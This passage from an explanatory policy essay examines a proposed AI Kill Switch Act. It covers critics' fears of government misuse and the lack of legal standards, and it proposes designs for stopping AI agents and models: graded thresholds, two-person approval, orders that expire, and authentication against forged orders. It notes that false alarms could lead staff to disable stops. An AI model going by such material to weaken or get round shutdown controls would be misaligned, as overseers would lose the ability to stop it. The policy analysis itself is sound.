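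Thierer thinks the power in the AI Kill Switch Act is far more likely to be misused, or to create unexpected problems, than to stop cyber intrusions. He says a government kill switch for a communications technology would be "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused. An official might use it to punish a company whose model had embarrassed the government, and the company would have trouble proving this if the evidence of danger was secret.

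The bill's published draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach (Virtualization Review, 2026). The sponsors later used the breach to promote the bill. Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the breach, but the draft's date counts against this.

The lack of clear standards is a more serious problem. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the work of the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues in writing about the order against Anthropic that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) raises the same concern about proposed kill switches, warning that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off and when that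 would be justified.

If a stop is triggered too easily, people may also disable or avoid it. An agent that has ten false alarms a month, each suspending it for half an hour, is out of service for five hours. A purchasing department might tolerate that, but an ambulance service could not, and its staff would be tempted to disable the alarm. For ambulance dispatch, an uncertain alarm should call a supervisor and switch the work to a simpler program, so that ambulances are still assigned. Firms might also respond to repeated needless stops by moving to open models on their own servers or to foreign models, which, as Thierer points out, American law does not govern.

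These problems are a reason to set a lower threshold for mild measures than for a shutdown, as O'Brien and colleagues do. A single engineer should be able to suspend one agent on weak evidence, because that is easy to reverse. Shutting down a model that thousands of organisations use should normally require better evidence and the agreement of two people. Requiring two people makes a missed stop more likely, as it does in two-out-of-two safety systems, so the law would need to let one person act if the other couldn't be reached within a few minutes.

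An emergency order could also expire after, say, 72 hours unless officials renewed it with evidence that the danger remained. Officials could then order a short shutdown before proving their case, but would have to justify a long one. Suppliers would need a secure way to check that an order was genuine, because an attacker who could forge one could cut off thousands of organisations at once.
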